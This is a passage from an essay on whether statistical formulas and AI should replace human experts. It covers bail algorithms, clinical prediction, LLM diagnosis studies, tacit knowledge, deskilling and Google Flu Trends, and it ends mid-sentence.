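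The formulas did better on average even though the experts had all the same information and more in most of the 136 studies, and never had less. Experience and training made little difference. Experts did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview, which many of them would have expected to help. The eight studies in which experts did better had nothing obvious in common. Grove and colleagues had hoped to find areas where human judgement was the better choice, but found none.

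Experiments on reoffending have since produced a similar pattern. An earlier study had found that ordinary people recruited online predicted reoffending as accurately as an algorithm. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) replicated this result in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, but found that algorithms did better in three other data sets. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right. That is closer to the working conditions of judges and parole boards, who don't get immediate feedback either.

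### Inconsistent experts

Experts do worse than statistical rules partly because they judge similar cases differently. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), call this unwanted variation noise and distinguish it from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, while one that gives a different weight each time you step on it is noisy.

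Noise between people can be large. In one study the book describes, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was seven years, but two judges picked at random differed by about three and a half years on the same case. Some of that difference is level noise, meaning that some judges are harsher overall. Some is pattern noise, as when a generally lenient judge is unusually hard on fraud. People are also inconsistent with themselves, which is called occasion noise. When software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two different days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

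Errors from noise don't cancel out, because each one falls on a different person. Suppose a prisoner's true risk of reoffending is 30%, and a parole officer puts it at 20% half the time and 40% the other half. The officer is right on average, but every estimate is off by 10 points. A formula that always gives 35% is biased, but it is off by only 5 points.

Judges may also use less of the information in front of them than they think. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes studies in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail, but a rule using only two factors best accounted for the decisions of three-quarters of them. A short rule can still be a good one, but a judge who relies on two factors and whose decisions vary from day to day has few advantages over a formula that uses twenty.

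Noise is a weaker argument for replacing human decision makers than it first appears, because organisations can reduce it in other ways. The average of four independent estimates has half the noise of one. Guidelines and structured interviews also help, and Kahneman and his co-authors recommend several such measures. A formula also repeats its own mistake in every case it handles, so one officer's prejudice can become the policy of a whole state. And some differences between judges reflect disagreement about values. For example, a judge may assess the risk correctly and still prefer releasing ten men who may reoffend to jailing one who won't.

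### Why the best prediction is a group average

Recht, a computer scientist, has a simpler explanation for the formulas' record. He thinks the way researchers score the comparison almost guarantees that the formulas will come out ahead.

Let x stand for everything in a person's file that both the expert and the rule may use. For Burgess's men, x is the number of favourable factors. Let y be 1 if the man violates parole and 0 if he doesn't. A forecaster gives a probability p that he will violate it. A common measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the man violates parole and 0.09 if he doesn't.

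Now sort the men into groups with the same x. Since the forecaster has nothing else to go on, everyone in a group should get the same p. Write q_x for the share of the group who went on to violate parole. A share q_x of the forecasts then score (1 − p)², and the rest score p², so the group's average is

q_x(1 − p)² + (1 − q_x)p²

which rearranges to

(p − q_x)² + q_x(1 − q_x)

The forecaster cannot control the second part, which comes from the mixture of outcomes within the group. The first part reaches its minimum, zero, when p = q_x. So the best forecast for each man is his group's violation rate. The group rates are known only afterwards, but old records are a good guide to them if the future resembles the past.

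In Burgess's table, 34.1% of the men with ten factors violated parole. Giving each of them a probability of 0.341 produces an average squared error of 0.225, the lowest possible with a single forecast for the group. An optimist who gives them all 0.2 has an error of 0.245. Random variation in the forecasts also increases the error. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.141 and 0.541 has the right average but an error of 0.265, because the variance of the forecasts, 0.04, is added to the 0.225.

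Varying the forecasts within a group improves accuracy only if the higher forecasts tend to go to the men who do violate parole. An expert whose forecasts average q_x in a group beats the group rate when twice the covariance between forecast and outcome (a measure of how much the two move together) exceeds the variance of the forecasts. An expert can therefore win by knowing something outside the file, such as that a man whose habits are on record has just broken his leg. But that knowledge has to predict the outcome well enough to offset the error that the extra variation adds.

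The best answer changes with the scoring method. If only the number of correct yes-or-no predictions counts, the forecaster should predict violation only in groups where more than half the men violate. In Burgess's table, those groups are the men with six factors or fewer, who make up 110 of the 1,000. If wrongly releasing a violator is twice as bad as wrongly holding someone who would have behaved, the threshold drops from a half to a third, and a board following the rule would hold 485 of the same 1,000 men. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": once people agree how to score decisions, the scoring method determines the best decision.

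Recht concludes that Meehl's contest between statistical rules and experts is "rigged" because researchers measure both by their average success. Statistical rules are built to maximise average success, so they win "almost by definition".

### How much the scoring explains

The algebra makes the record less surprising but doesn't fully explain it. It sets a limit on what anyone can achieve with the facts in x, but it doesn't show that any actual formula comes close to that limit, and many of the formulas in the studies were built with no serious attempt to do so. Burgess gave every factor the same weight. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment, a researcher set the weights by judgement about earlier work, and several of the inputs were psychiatrists' own impressions, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character. The resulting scale still identified 90% of the patients who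 went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists identified 52%.

The algebra also doesn't rule out experts winning when they have extra information, as they did in most of the 136 studies. That information could have improved their predictions by more than their inconsistency worsened them. It hardly ever did, which is an empirical finding about people that nobody could have derived from the scoring rule.

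When a clinician feels surer than usual about a case, Meehl's answer was to count how often the clinician is right when feeling that way. It's hard to see what other test of accuracy experts could ask for. Anyone who rejects this one needs to explain how else a patient or taxpayer could tell a gifted clinician from a merely confident one.

Recht's argument does weaken the case for replacement by showing what the contests leave out. They cover decisions that someone has already reduced to a few possible outcomes and a file of recorded facts, and any benefit the score omits doesn't count. A parole board that releases a dying man out of mercy gets no credit if he violates his parole and no extra credit if he doesn't. Recht points out that doctors and trial judges often consider such benefits, and that the effect on the individual matters more to that person than the effect on the average. Automating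 a decision can also mean reducing it to the few outcomes and recorded facts that a rule can use.

A formula stays accurate only if the group rates behind it stay roughly the same, and often they don't. Technology companies constantly retrain their systems for this reason, but Recht notes that medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they lose their accuracy within years. A fair comparison of experts and formulas would include these outdated formulas. Recht also worries that experts who defer to formulas will lose their skill.

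Meehl would have accepted much of this. Recht stresses that Meehl never proposed eliminating clinicians and hoped to automate only part of their work. The studies support that position well, but they give much weaker support for handing a decision over to a statistical rule when its purpose goes beyond predicting the outcome.

### Bail decisions in New York

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. This is closer to Meehl's question than most legal decisions because it depends largely on predicting what the defendant will do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested an algorithm on past bail cases from New York City. The test faced two obstacles that Meehl's contests mostly avoided.

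The first problem is selective labels, which means that an outcome is known only if an earlier decision allowed it to be observed. If the algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, nobody knows whether that person would have come back to court. The outcome for a released defendant with a similar file isn't a reliable substitute, because the judge may have jailed this one for a good reason that isn't in the file, such as a gang tattoo.

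Their solution relied on the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random, while some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 from a similar group. The algorithm can pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which leaves 80 to compare with the strict judge's 80. This requires no guessing about anyone's behaviour, because the records show what all 90 did after release. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

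This works best if lenient and strict judges are equally good at assessing defendants. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu warn that studies using this kind of random assignment can be highly misleading when decision makers differ in skill. If the lenient judge was also better at assessing defendants, the algorithm's 80 is partly due to that judge's earlier screening.

The other obstacle is "omitted payoffs". A judge may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may serve another goal well. Studying bail reduces this problem because the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, not, for example, what punishment the defendant deserves. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the gains remained if judges gave weight to violent crime, race, or a defendant's job or family.

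The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a risk of 48%. They seemed to give the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and jailing low-risk people accused of something serious. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just the next most dangerous defendants.

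In the simulations, following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These are two ends of a trade-off, so a city couldn't have had both. Crime here mostly means failing to appear in court, although violent crime fell too. The gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

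The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, without using data on what defendants did afterwards. Decisions based on this model reduced crime by more than the judges' real decisions did. Its only information about risk came from the judges' decisions, so its advantage presumably came from applying their own habits more consistently, which supports the argument about noise.

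This is probably the best single piece of evidence for replacing human decision makers in a serious public matter. But it is a simulation with a purpose-built machine learning model, and most risk scores that courts use have simpler, older designs. The one randomised trial that gave judges a risk score found no significant change in their errors, though the judges were free to ignore the score.

### Which judges, and which decisions

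Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reanalyzed the same New York data with fewer assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled the judges and compared them with one algorithm, which makes sense if judges want and see roughly the same things in court. Rambachan examined judges one at a time and let their preferences and private information differ.

Almost any decision can be excused if the judge may have had private information or unusual preferences. Rambachan therefore restricted which preferences were allowed. For instance, a judge might treat defendants differently by race, but a history of missed court dates could matter only because it helps predict another. Rambachan again used random assignment to limit how often the jailed defendants could have missed court if released. Then, among defendants of the same race, Rambachan looked for groups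 the judge had released who missed court more often than the maximum possible rate for a group the judge had jailed. No combination of private information and permitted preferences can explain this pattern, so the judge must have made a mistake about risk.

At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. The true share may be higher, because the test counts a judge as mistaken only when no explanation could justify the decisions. The mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, whom the judges did not distinguish sharply enough.

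In a 2022 draft, Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who had made these mistakes. An algorithm that took over only the very low-risk and very high-risk cases never did worse than the judges and did up to 20% better. When it took over all of those judges' decisions, the results were mixed, and for some ways of weighing missed court dates against time in jail, it did up to 25% worse. Both percentages are worst-case estimates, which assume that jailed defendants would have behaved in the least favourable way the data allowed. Full automation could therefore do harm even where judges have proven faults, though the records don't establish that it would.

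This is a problem for McAfee's version of the thesis, in which better predictions are a reason to hand over the whole decision. The New York data strongly support giving software the cases at the extremes, where the judges' mistakes can be demonstrated, but the argument for giving it the cases in between is much less certain.

### Recent contests between AI and doctors

Someone had to turn a case into numbers before Meehl's formulas could be applied. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a doctor's notes as written, so researchers can now compare machine and expert judgment using far more of the patient's file. Emergency medicine has become a popular setting for these comparisons.

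*Performance evaluation of large language models* compares fifteen junior doctors with five models on the records of 154 emergency patients treated at a hospital in Zhejiang, China, between January and May 2025. The doctors named the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, did so 90% of the time, and two others reached 86%. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, the doctors were specialists and the gap was smaller. They scored 92%, and three versions of ChatGPT scored between 97% and 99%. The researchers in that study saw no clear evidence that the models were better at diagnosis.

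A much larger test, in which the models appear to do worse, measured how often they agreed with doctors. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* covers 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, whom doctors had graded on arrival by how urgently they needed care. The two best of seven models gave the same grade as the doctors 61.7% of the time. Because the doctors' grades were the standard, every disagreement counted against the model, even if the doctor was wrong.

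Newer models had overtaken those in all three studies by late 2026, so the scores are better read as a lower bound on what current models can do. The larger problem is that the studies tested diagnosis on cases doctors had already dealt with. Diagnosis is a judgement about what is already true of the patient rather than a forecast of what a treatment will do, so the studies cannot show whether patients would have recovered faster or died less often if the model had been in charge. To find that out, a hospital would have to let the model's advice determine care for some randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes.

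A recent comparison from the courts does use later behaviour, although its software is a simple nine-factor score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, which recommends whether a defendant should go free on a signature or have to post cash bail. The study found that the score made more mistakes than judges working without it, and in particular that it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble without having to post it.

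## What experience adds and recorded data leave out

People who work with analytics systems often complain that these systems devalue experience. For example, a nurse with thirty years on the ward may see the hospital buy a risk score whose designers never spoke to a nurse. Evidence that formulas match or beat experts on average does little to answer the nurse's complaint, which is about what the formula misses in particular patients.

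The complaint that recorded data leave out what experience adds combines three claims. The first is that practitioners know things they can't write down. The second is that some facts about a case could be recorded but aren't. The third is that people lose skills they stop using, so once a system takes over their work, they lose the ability to do it without the system. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one could be true even if the others aren't.

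### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that we can know more than we can tell. People can recognise a familiar face among thousands but can't say how they do it. Polanyi's earlier example was riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering into each wobble, and the slower the bicycle is going, the tighter the curve has to be. Cyclists don't calculate this, and learning the formula for the curve won't keep a beginner from falling off.

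The economist Friedrich Hayek was concerned with more ordinary knowledge. "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), an argument against central economic planning, gives the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half empty. The shipper could easily write down which ship has room this week, but such facts are scattered among many people and soon go out of date. Officials who compile statistics also lose these facts by lumping together things that differ in place or quality. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

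In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott collected cases where planners had ignored practical know-how, which he called by the Greek word *metis*. In one case, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which were easier to count and cut. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott also pointed out that a captain who can cross an ocean by general rules of navigation still hands the ship over to a local pilot at the harbour.

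Machine learning gets around much of Polanyi's argument, which sounds like the most serious obstacle to automation. A programmer can't write down a rule that nobody can state, but a system can learn from plenty of examples labelled with the right answers. Phones now recognise faces, Polanyi's own example of a skill people can't explain. Hayek's argument has also lost some force, since a retailer like Alibaba can collect stock levels from every warehouse far faster than any planner could in 1945. Hayek's argument still applies to whatever the retailer doesn't measure.

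A prediction system can miss useful information that people leave out of its data. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, reanalysed an experiment with photos of groups who had just attempted an escape room. Volunteers looked at each photo and guessed whether the group had solved the puzzles and got out. The software got only a list of 33 features, such as the number of people and their spread of ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, and the best set of volunteers 67.3%. But among groups that the software rated about equally likely to succeed, the volunteers' guesses still helped to predict which ones had. The volunteers had noticed something that wasn't on the list, though they may not have been able to name it. Software that analysed the photos themselves might have detected it too.

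Some of what people learn from experience can also be written down as simple rules. *Decoding human behavior with big data* (Katsikopoulos and Canellas, 2022) reviewed evidence that complex algorithms don't consistently predict human behaviour better than simple rules of thumb, and do worse in some areas, including elections and bail. This evidence weakens the case for complex algorithms more than it strengthens the case for experts, because anyone who applies a rule of thumb the same way every time is using a formula.

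### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to the study of expert intuition with opposing views. Klein had studied fire commanders who chose good plans under pressure without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and found that his confident judgements barely predicted their later performance. In their joint paper, "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (2009), they reported that they largely agreed.

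Kahneman and Klein treat intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back what the expert learned from earlier ones. Sound intuition therefore requires a regular environment and long practice with feedback, the two conditions that McAfee later adopted. An environment is regular if the signs an expert can observe have a stable connection with what happens next, even if the outcome is uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, for example, but a good player can still learn the odds. Kahneman and Klein thought that firefighters and nurses often met both conditions, and that stock pickers and long-range political forecasters did not. They also warned that experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound.

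In one study, nurses could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and listed the signs they had used, some of which were missing from the medical literature. The nurses' knowledge was valuable and tacit, but with enough effort other people could write down a good part of it.

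Bail judges are badly placed to learn in this way because they can't see many of their own mistakes. When they detain a defendant, they never find out how that person would have behaved if released. This problem, known as selective labels, also makes bail hard for researchers to study.

Meeting both conditions makes an expert's intuition worth listening to, but a formula might still do better. Kahneman and Klein expected algorithms to win where the signs are weak, because software uses weak signs consistently. They also expected algorithms to win where events are almost perfectly regular, as with driverless airport trains, because people's attention lapses. They said an algorithm's requirements include a good list of variables, a measurable outcome, enough similar past cases, and conditions that won't soon change. Where those are missing, an experienced person may be the best option available.

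### The individual and the class

Gordon Allport objected that a delinquent's chances belong to that person and not to a class of delinquents. His objection has more merit than Bradford Hill's reply about earlier patients suggests. Allport also said that anyone who knew all the causes at work in a case could predict it perfectly, so his objection is partly that the statistician's class is too broad.

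Grove and Meehl accept that this is a real problem and illustrate it with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. Insurance tables give one figure for 75-year-old white men. The figure is higher for those who also have a damaged heart valve, lower for those who have given up smoking and walk five miles a day, and higher again for those with an enlarged heart. Meehl belonged to all of these groups, and each figure is correct for its group.

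People in a narrower class resemble the person more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the class's rate is less reliable. Ten yes-or-no facts divide a population into 1,024 classes, many of which may be nearly empty. An expert who knows an eleventh fact puts the person in an even narrower class, often one for which nobody has counts. The expert then has to guess how much that fact matters, usually from experience with other people.

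### The broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, a sociologist has a formula that gives a certain professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would stick with the 84%. Researchers leave such facts out of formulas because each one is rare, but there are so many kinds that together they may affect many cases.

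Meehl replied that exceptions can be scored too. Where the expert and the formula agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where the expert overrules the formula. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall. Studies show that they seldom do, so most of their exceptions can't have been comparable to a broken leg. Grove and Meehl add that a broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula. Unlike a parole board's feeling that a prisoner has changed, it is easy to verify and its effect is well known.

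This argument has a gap, because experts disagree with formulas for two reasons. They may have spotted something special about the case, or they may be weighing the ordinary facts differently and less consistently. If an expert and a formula disagree on 200 yes-or-no predictions, exactly one of them is right each time.

| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Expert right | Formula right |
|---|---|---|---|
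| Something special about the case | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Different weighing of ordinary facts | 160 | 64 | 96 |
| Total | 200 | 94 | 106 |

The formula is right more often overall, although the expert is right in three-quarters of the 40 cases involving special circumstances. The best policy is to follow the formula except in those 40 cases, which gets 126 right. The worst is to have the expert ignore special circumstances but otherwise decide as before, which gets only 74 right. Grove and Meehl thought experts should learn to overrule formulas rarely and only for very clear reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated disagreements over special circumstances from other disagreements.

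### Testing for knowledge the formula lacks

Researchers have since found ways to test whether experts use information that a formula lacks, even when the formula is more accurate. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure, but leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse.

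The doctors were cautious and admitted 86% of the patients. Their decisions were correct 55% of the time, meaning that they admitted someone who needed hospital care or sent home someone who didn't. A rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and would have admitted 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors.

To test whether the doctors knew anything beyond the nine facts, the researchers paired patients who were identical on all nine. In 44 of 1,000 such pairs, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. Without extra knowledge, the doctors would have admitted the wrong patient in about half of these 44 pairs, but they admitted the right one in 42.

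This is strong evidence that the doctors knew something the score left out, though it mattered in only a few pairs out of every hundred. One weakness is that "needing hospital care" included receiving urgent treatment in hospital, which is easier to get for patients already there. The researchers reduce this problem by also counting patients who came back within 30 days, and they note that specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided on the treatment. The result also doesn't show that a computer couldn't have used the same information. If the missing fact was often that the patient took blood thinners, the hospital could add it to the score.

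X-rays allow a cleaner comparison because the radiologist and the software see the same image. In the 2024 paper with the escape-room photos, Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at spotting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But for 148 of the patients, nearly 30%, every algorithm reported a collapse, and the radiologists could identify some of the healthy patients among them. One radiologist cleared 43% of the healthy patients in this group but missed 16% of the real cases.

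These radiologists had no unrecorded facts to draw on, so any advantage came from how they read the image. But a majority vote of five other radiologists determined the "right" answer for each X-ray, so habits that radiologists share could look like expertise. The algorithms also date from around 2020, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

### Judges who overrule the algorithm

The most detailed evidence about exceptions comes from bail decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also included information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge, the defendant's address and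 an official's comments. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

A judge might overrule the algorithm just to be more lenient or more strict, so the researchers separated leniency from skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% the algorithm rated safest would have missed court or been arrested again. Some of those people had been jailed, so there was no record of how they would have behaved if released. Because cases reached judges more or less at random, as in the New York study, the researchers could measure how misconduct varied with judges' leniency. They extended that trend to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below a given risk score had been released.

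On average, overruling the algorithm raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This supports McAfee's claim about experts who second-guess algorithms, at least for typical judges.

The remaining 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm. This estimate is rough. Its standard error is 6.1 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero. The estimated share fell to 5% when judges were compared with a more sophisticated algorithm. Still, luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges. Those who did relatively well in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise.

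Years of experience did not predict which judges did well, which weakens the case for valuing experience in itself. Political affiliation and having been a prosecutor did not predict it either. The only clear predictor was having worked in law enforcement, and judges with that background did worse.

To learn what the better judges were doing, the researchers modeled each group's decisions using the facts that the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they were getting something useful from information outside those facts. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so what they added seems to have been mostly noise. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in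 misconduct. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, and the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race.

The comparison between the groups is loose because Angelova and colleagues counted judges as "high-skill" unless they were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, so some in the better group probably were worse. The setting also limits what we can learn from the study about face-to-face judgement, since the judges usually made up their minds from the report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Most of their "private information" was on paper in front of them, but the algorithm didn't use it.

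A court could track how each judge's overrides turn out and let only judges with a good record make them, much as Meehl would have advised. But while the researchers could estimate the share of good judges, they mostly couldn't say with confidence whether a particular judge was one of them, even with more than three years of data.

### When extra knowledge changes the decision

An expert can know something the software doesn't without being worth consulting. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that extra information helps only if it might change what someone does. Write V(b) for the expected payoff of the best action when the decision maker's belief is b. The value of consulting the expert is then

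E[V(belief after hearing the expert)] − V(belief before)

Suppose software estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist's opinion would move that estimate to either 45% or 15%, both equally likely. If treating a sick patient and leaving a healthy one alone each score 1 point, and mistakes score 0, the hospital should treat only when the chance is above 50%. Both possible estimates are below that, so the radiologist's opinion would make the forecast more accurate but have no value for this decision.

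Suppose that treating a sick patient is worth 5 points. The hospital should now treat whenever the chance of illness is above one in six. Without the radiologist's opinion, it treats the patient, for an expected 1.5 points. With the opinion, it treats if the chance is 45%, for an expected 2.25 points, and doesn't treat if the chance is 15%, for an expected 0.85. These average 1.55 points, so the opinion is now worth 0.05 points, although the radiologist knows no more than before.

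Shah and colleagues studied five radiologists assessing 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When false alarms and missed cases counted equally, radiologists who added more information also tended to improve decisions more. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed case, consulting the radiologist had any estimated value in only 7 of the 25 radiologist-condition pairs. Even where software and radiologist disagreed most, the radiologist's view would have left the decision unchanged about 97% of the time.

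A hospital should therefore have a person check the cases where they might change the decision, which are not always the ones they know most about. The choice of cases also depends on how much weight the hospital gives each outcome. If it gives too little weight to something, such as the harm of a missed diagnosis, it will also undervalue the expert who could have prevented that harm.

### What language models can read

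Grove and Meehl argued in 1996 that anything in a document can be turned into data, for example by counting how often nurses describe someone as aggressive. They admitted that this loses the flavour of the original, but doubted that the flavour improved predictions. A language model loses much less of it, and Recht observes that machines can read a growing range of material.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi divide what influences a judge into recorded facts, facts only the judge can observe (such as signs of remorse), and noise (such as tiredness). Language models can move many facts from the second category to the first. In the bail study, the judge's report included an official's comment that a defendant seemed mentally ill, but the algorithm didn't use it. A language model could read that comment, along with a transcript of the hearing. Angelova and colleagues didn't test this, because even their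 more sophisticated algorithm used only the original inputs.

A note still contains only what somebody noticed and thought worth writing down. In the bleeding study, the records of patients who had rarely seen a doctor might have omitted their use of blood thinners. A model that talks to patients could ask them about it, which the formulas Meehl studied could not do. It would have more trouble with a patient who is confused or unconscious, or with something that nobody thinks to mention.

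Many of the notes also come from experts. Alur and colleagues' 2024 paper treats a doctor's free-text notes as human input, like the doctor's prediction. Software that uses a nurse's remark that a patient "looks unwell" relies on the nurse's experience, and a hospital that removed the nurse would lose such remarks. Language models are therefore a better reason to let software combine the facts than to remove the people who gather them.

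More information can also make decisions worse, as the weaker bail judges showed. A model needs many past cases with known outcomes to learn which details in a long file matter, and rare circumstances provide too few. It may not need such cases for an actual broken leg, since it can draw on general knowledge about hip casts. It's harder to say whether it would assess a prisoner's change of heart any better than a parole board does.

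### Losing skills through disuse

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had started using it.

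The study compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced the software and some in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it was probably not due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, which strongly affect how often doctors find growths.

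Something other than lost skill may have contributed. According to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, doctors using the AI found growths in 25.3% of patients. That is lower than the 28.4% they had found without it before, even though numerous trials have found that such software increases detection. The doctors may have got worse by more than the software could make up for, but the later patients may instead have had fewer growths, or the clinics may have changed in some other way. A before-and-after study can't rule out these other explanations. The Decoder notes that the study also covered only one AI system and only very experienced doctors, so it offers little evidence about trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

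If the effect is real, the cause may be reduced attention more than lost knowledge. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI. Three months seems a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what a growth looks like, but long enough to get used to waiting for the software to point it out. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Testing the same doctors again after some months without the software would help show which had occurred.

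Skill loss is an objection to decision support at least as much as to replacement. Under decision support, a person is there to catch the software's mistakes, but relying on the software makes them less able to do so. This could be an argument for ending human checks altogether, but only where nobody will need the skill again. Hospitals need people who can take over when the software fails, notice when it has become less accurate, and supply the right answers for testing new systems, as the five radiologists did in the X-ray study. The Decoder reports that experts want doctors to practise regularly without AI, which would also show a hospital whether the doctors' detection rates were falling.

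## Why accurate forecasts about people are hard to get and may not help

If a system goes wrong because its data leave things out, the obvious remedy is to collect more data. Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued for an extreme version of this idea in his 2008 essay "The End of Theory". He claimed that nobody needs to know why people do what they do, as long as someone records enough of it. He cited Google, which matched advertisements to web pages without any theory of either. "Correlation is enough", he wrote, and scientists could stop building models of cause and effect.

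In "Critical Questions for Big Data" (2012), danah boyd and Kate Crawford argued that bigger data are not always better data. A billion tweets, for example, cover only people who tweet, who may differ from the rest of the population. Very large data sets also contain many meaningless patterns, such as a correlation they cite between American share prices and butter production in Bangladesh. The geographer Rob Kitchin added in 2014 that data are never free of theory, because people decide what to record and how. He accepted searching for patterns, provided scientists then tested the explanations these suggested. Hofman, Sharma and Watts, in *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (2017), also treat prediction and explanation as complements, and they call for research on how far anyone can predict complex social systems.

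Anderson was right that some jobs don't require a theory. A bakery can order cakes without knowing why customers buy them. Going without a theory gets risky when the cause of a pattern changes, because the old data contain no sign of the change.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the United States from people's searches. Its engineers had compared 50 million search terms with official figures on doctor visits and kept the 45 that tracked those figures most closely. Google's estimates were available almost immediately, while the official figures took a week or two to appear.

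Google's flu estimates, which were based on searches, were too low when swine flu spread out of season in 2009, and in early 2013 they were about twice the official figure. "The Parable of Google Flu" (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, found that they had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Google had picked the search terms from 50 million candidates to match only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to fit by luck or because they also peak in winter. The engineers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, for example. Google also kept changing its search engine, for instance by suggesting related searches, which probably led people to look up flu more often whether or not they were ill.

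Projecting forward the official figures from a couple of weeks earlier would have been more accurate than Google's estimates, and combining the two was more accurate still. So the search data were useful, but only alongside the slow official count they were supposed to replace.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Flu Trends estimated totals for whole regions. Decisions about people need a forecast for each person, which is harder because individual quirks no longer average out. The best-known test of such forecasts is a contest that Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*.

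The contest used a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at birth and when the child was one, three, five and nine. In 2017, before the age-15 results were public, the organisers released 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, plus six outcomes at age 15 for half of them. The outcomes were the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the household was evicted, whether the main caregiver lost a job, and whether the caregiver took job training. In all, 160 teams predicted these outcomes for families whose results the organisers had held back.

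The organisers scored the predictions with R², which compares them with guessing the average for everyone:

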